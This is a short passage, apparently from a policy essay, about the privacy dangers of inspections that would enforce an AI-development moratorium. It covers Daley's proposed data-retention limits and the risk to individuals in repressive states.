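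Daley's proposed limits on how long inspectors keep data could also help individuals, especially if an independent body checked that inspectors followed them. Daley would give the inspected party, usually the government or company itself, the evidence of how inspectors handled data. An agreement could also forbid officials from using the findings for anything except compliance, although governments would have trouble enforcing that rule inside another country. In a repressive state, a person flagged by mistake could be imprisoned.

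The danger would probably increase as a long moratorium pushed inspections beyond large data centres to small clusters, private conversations and individual researchers.
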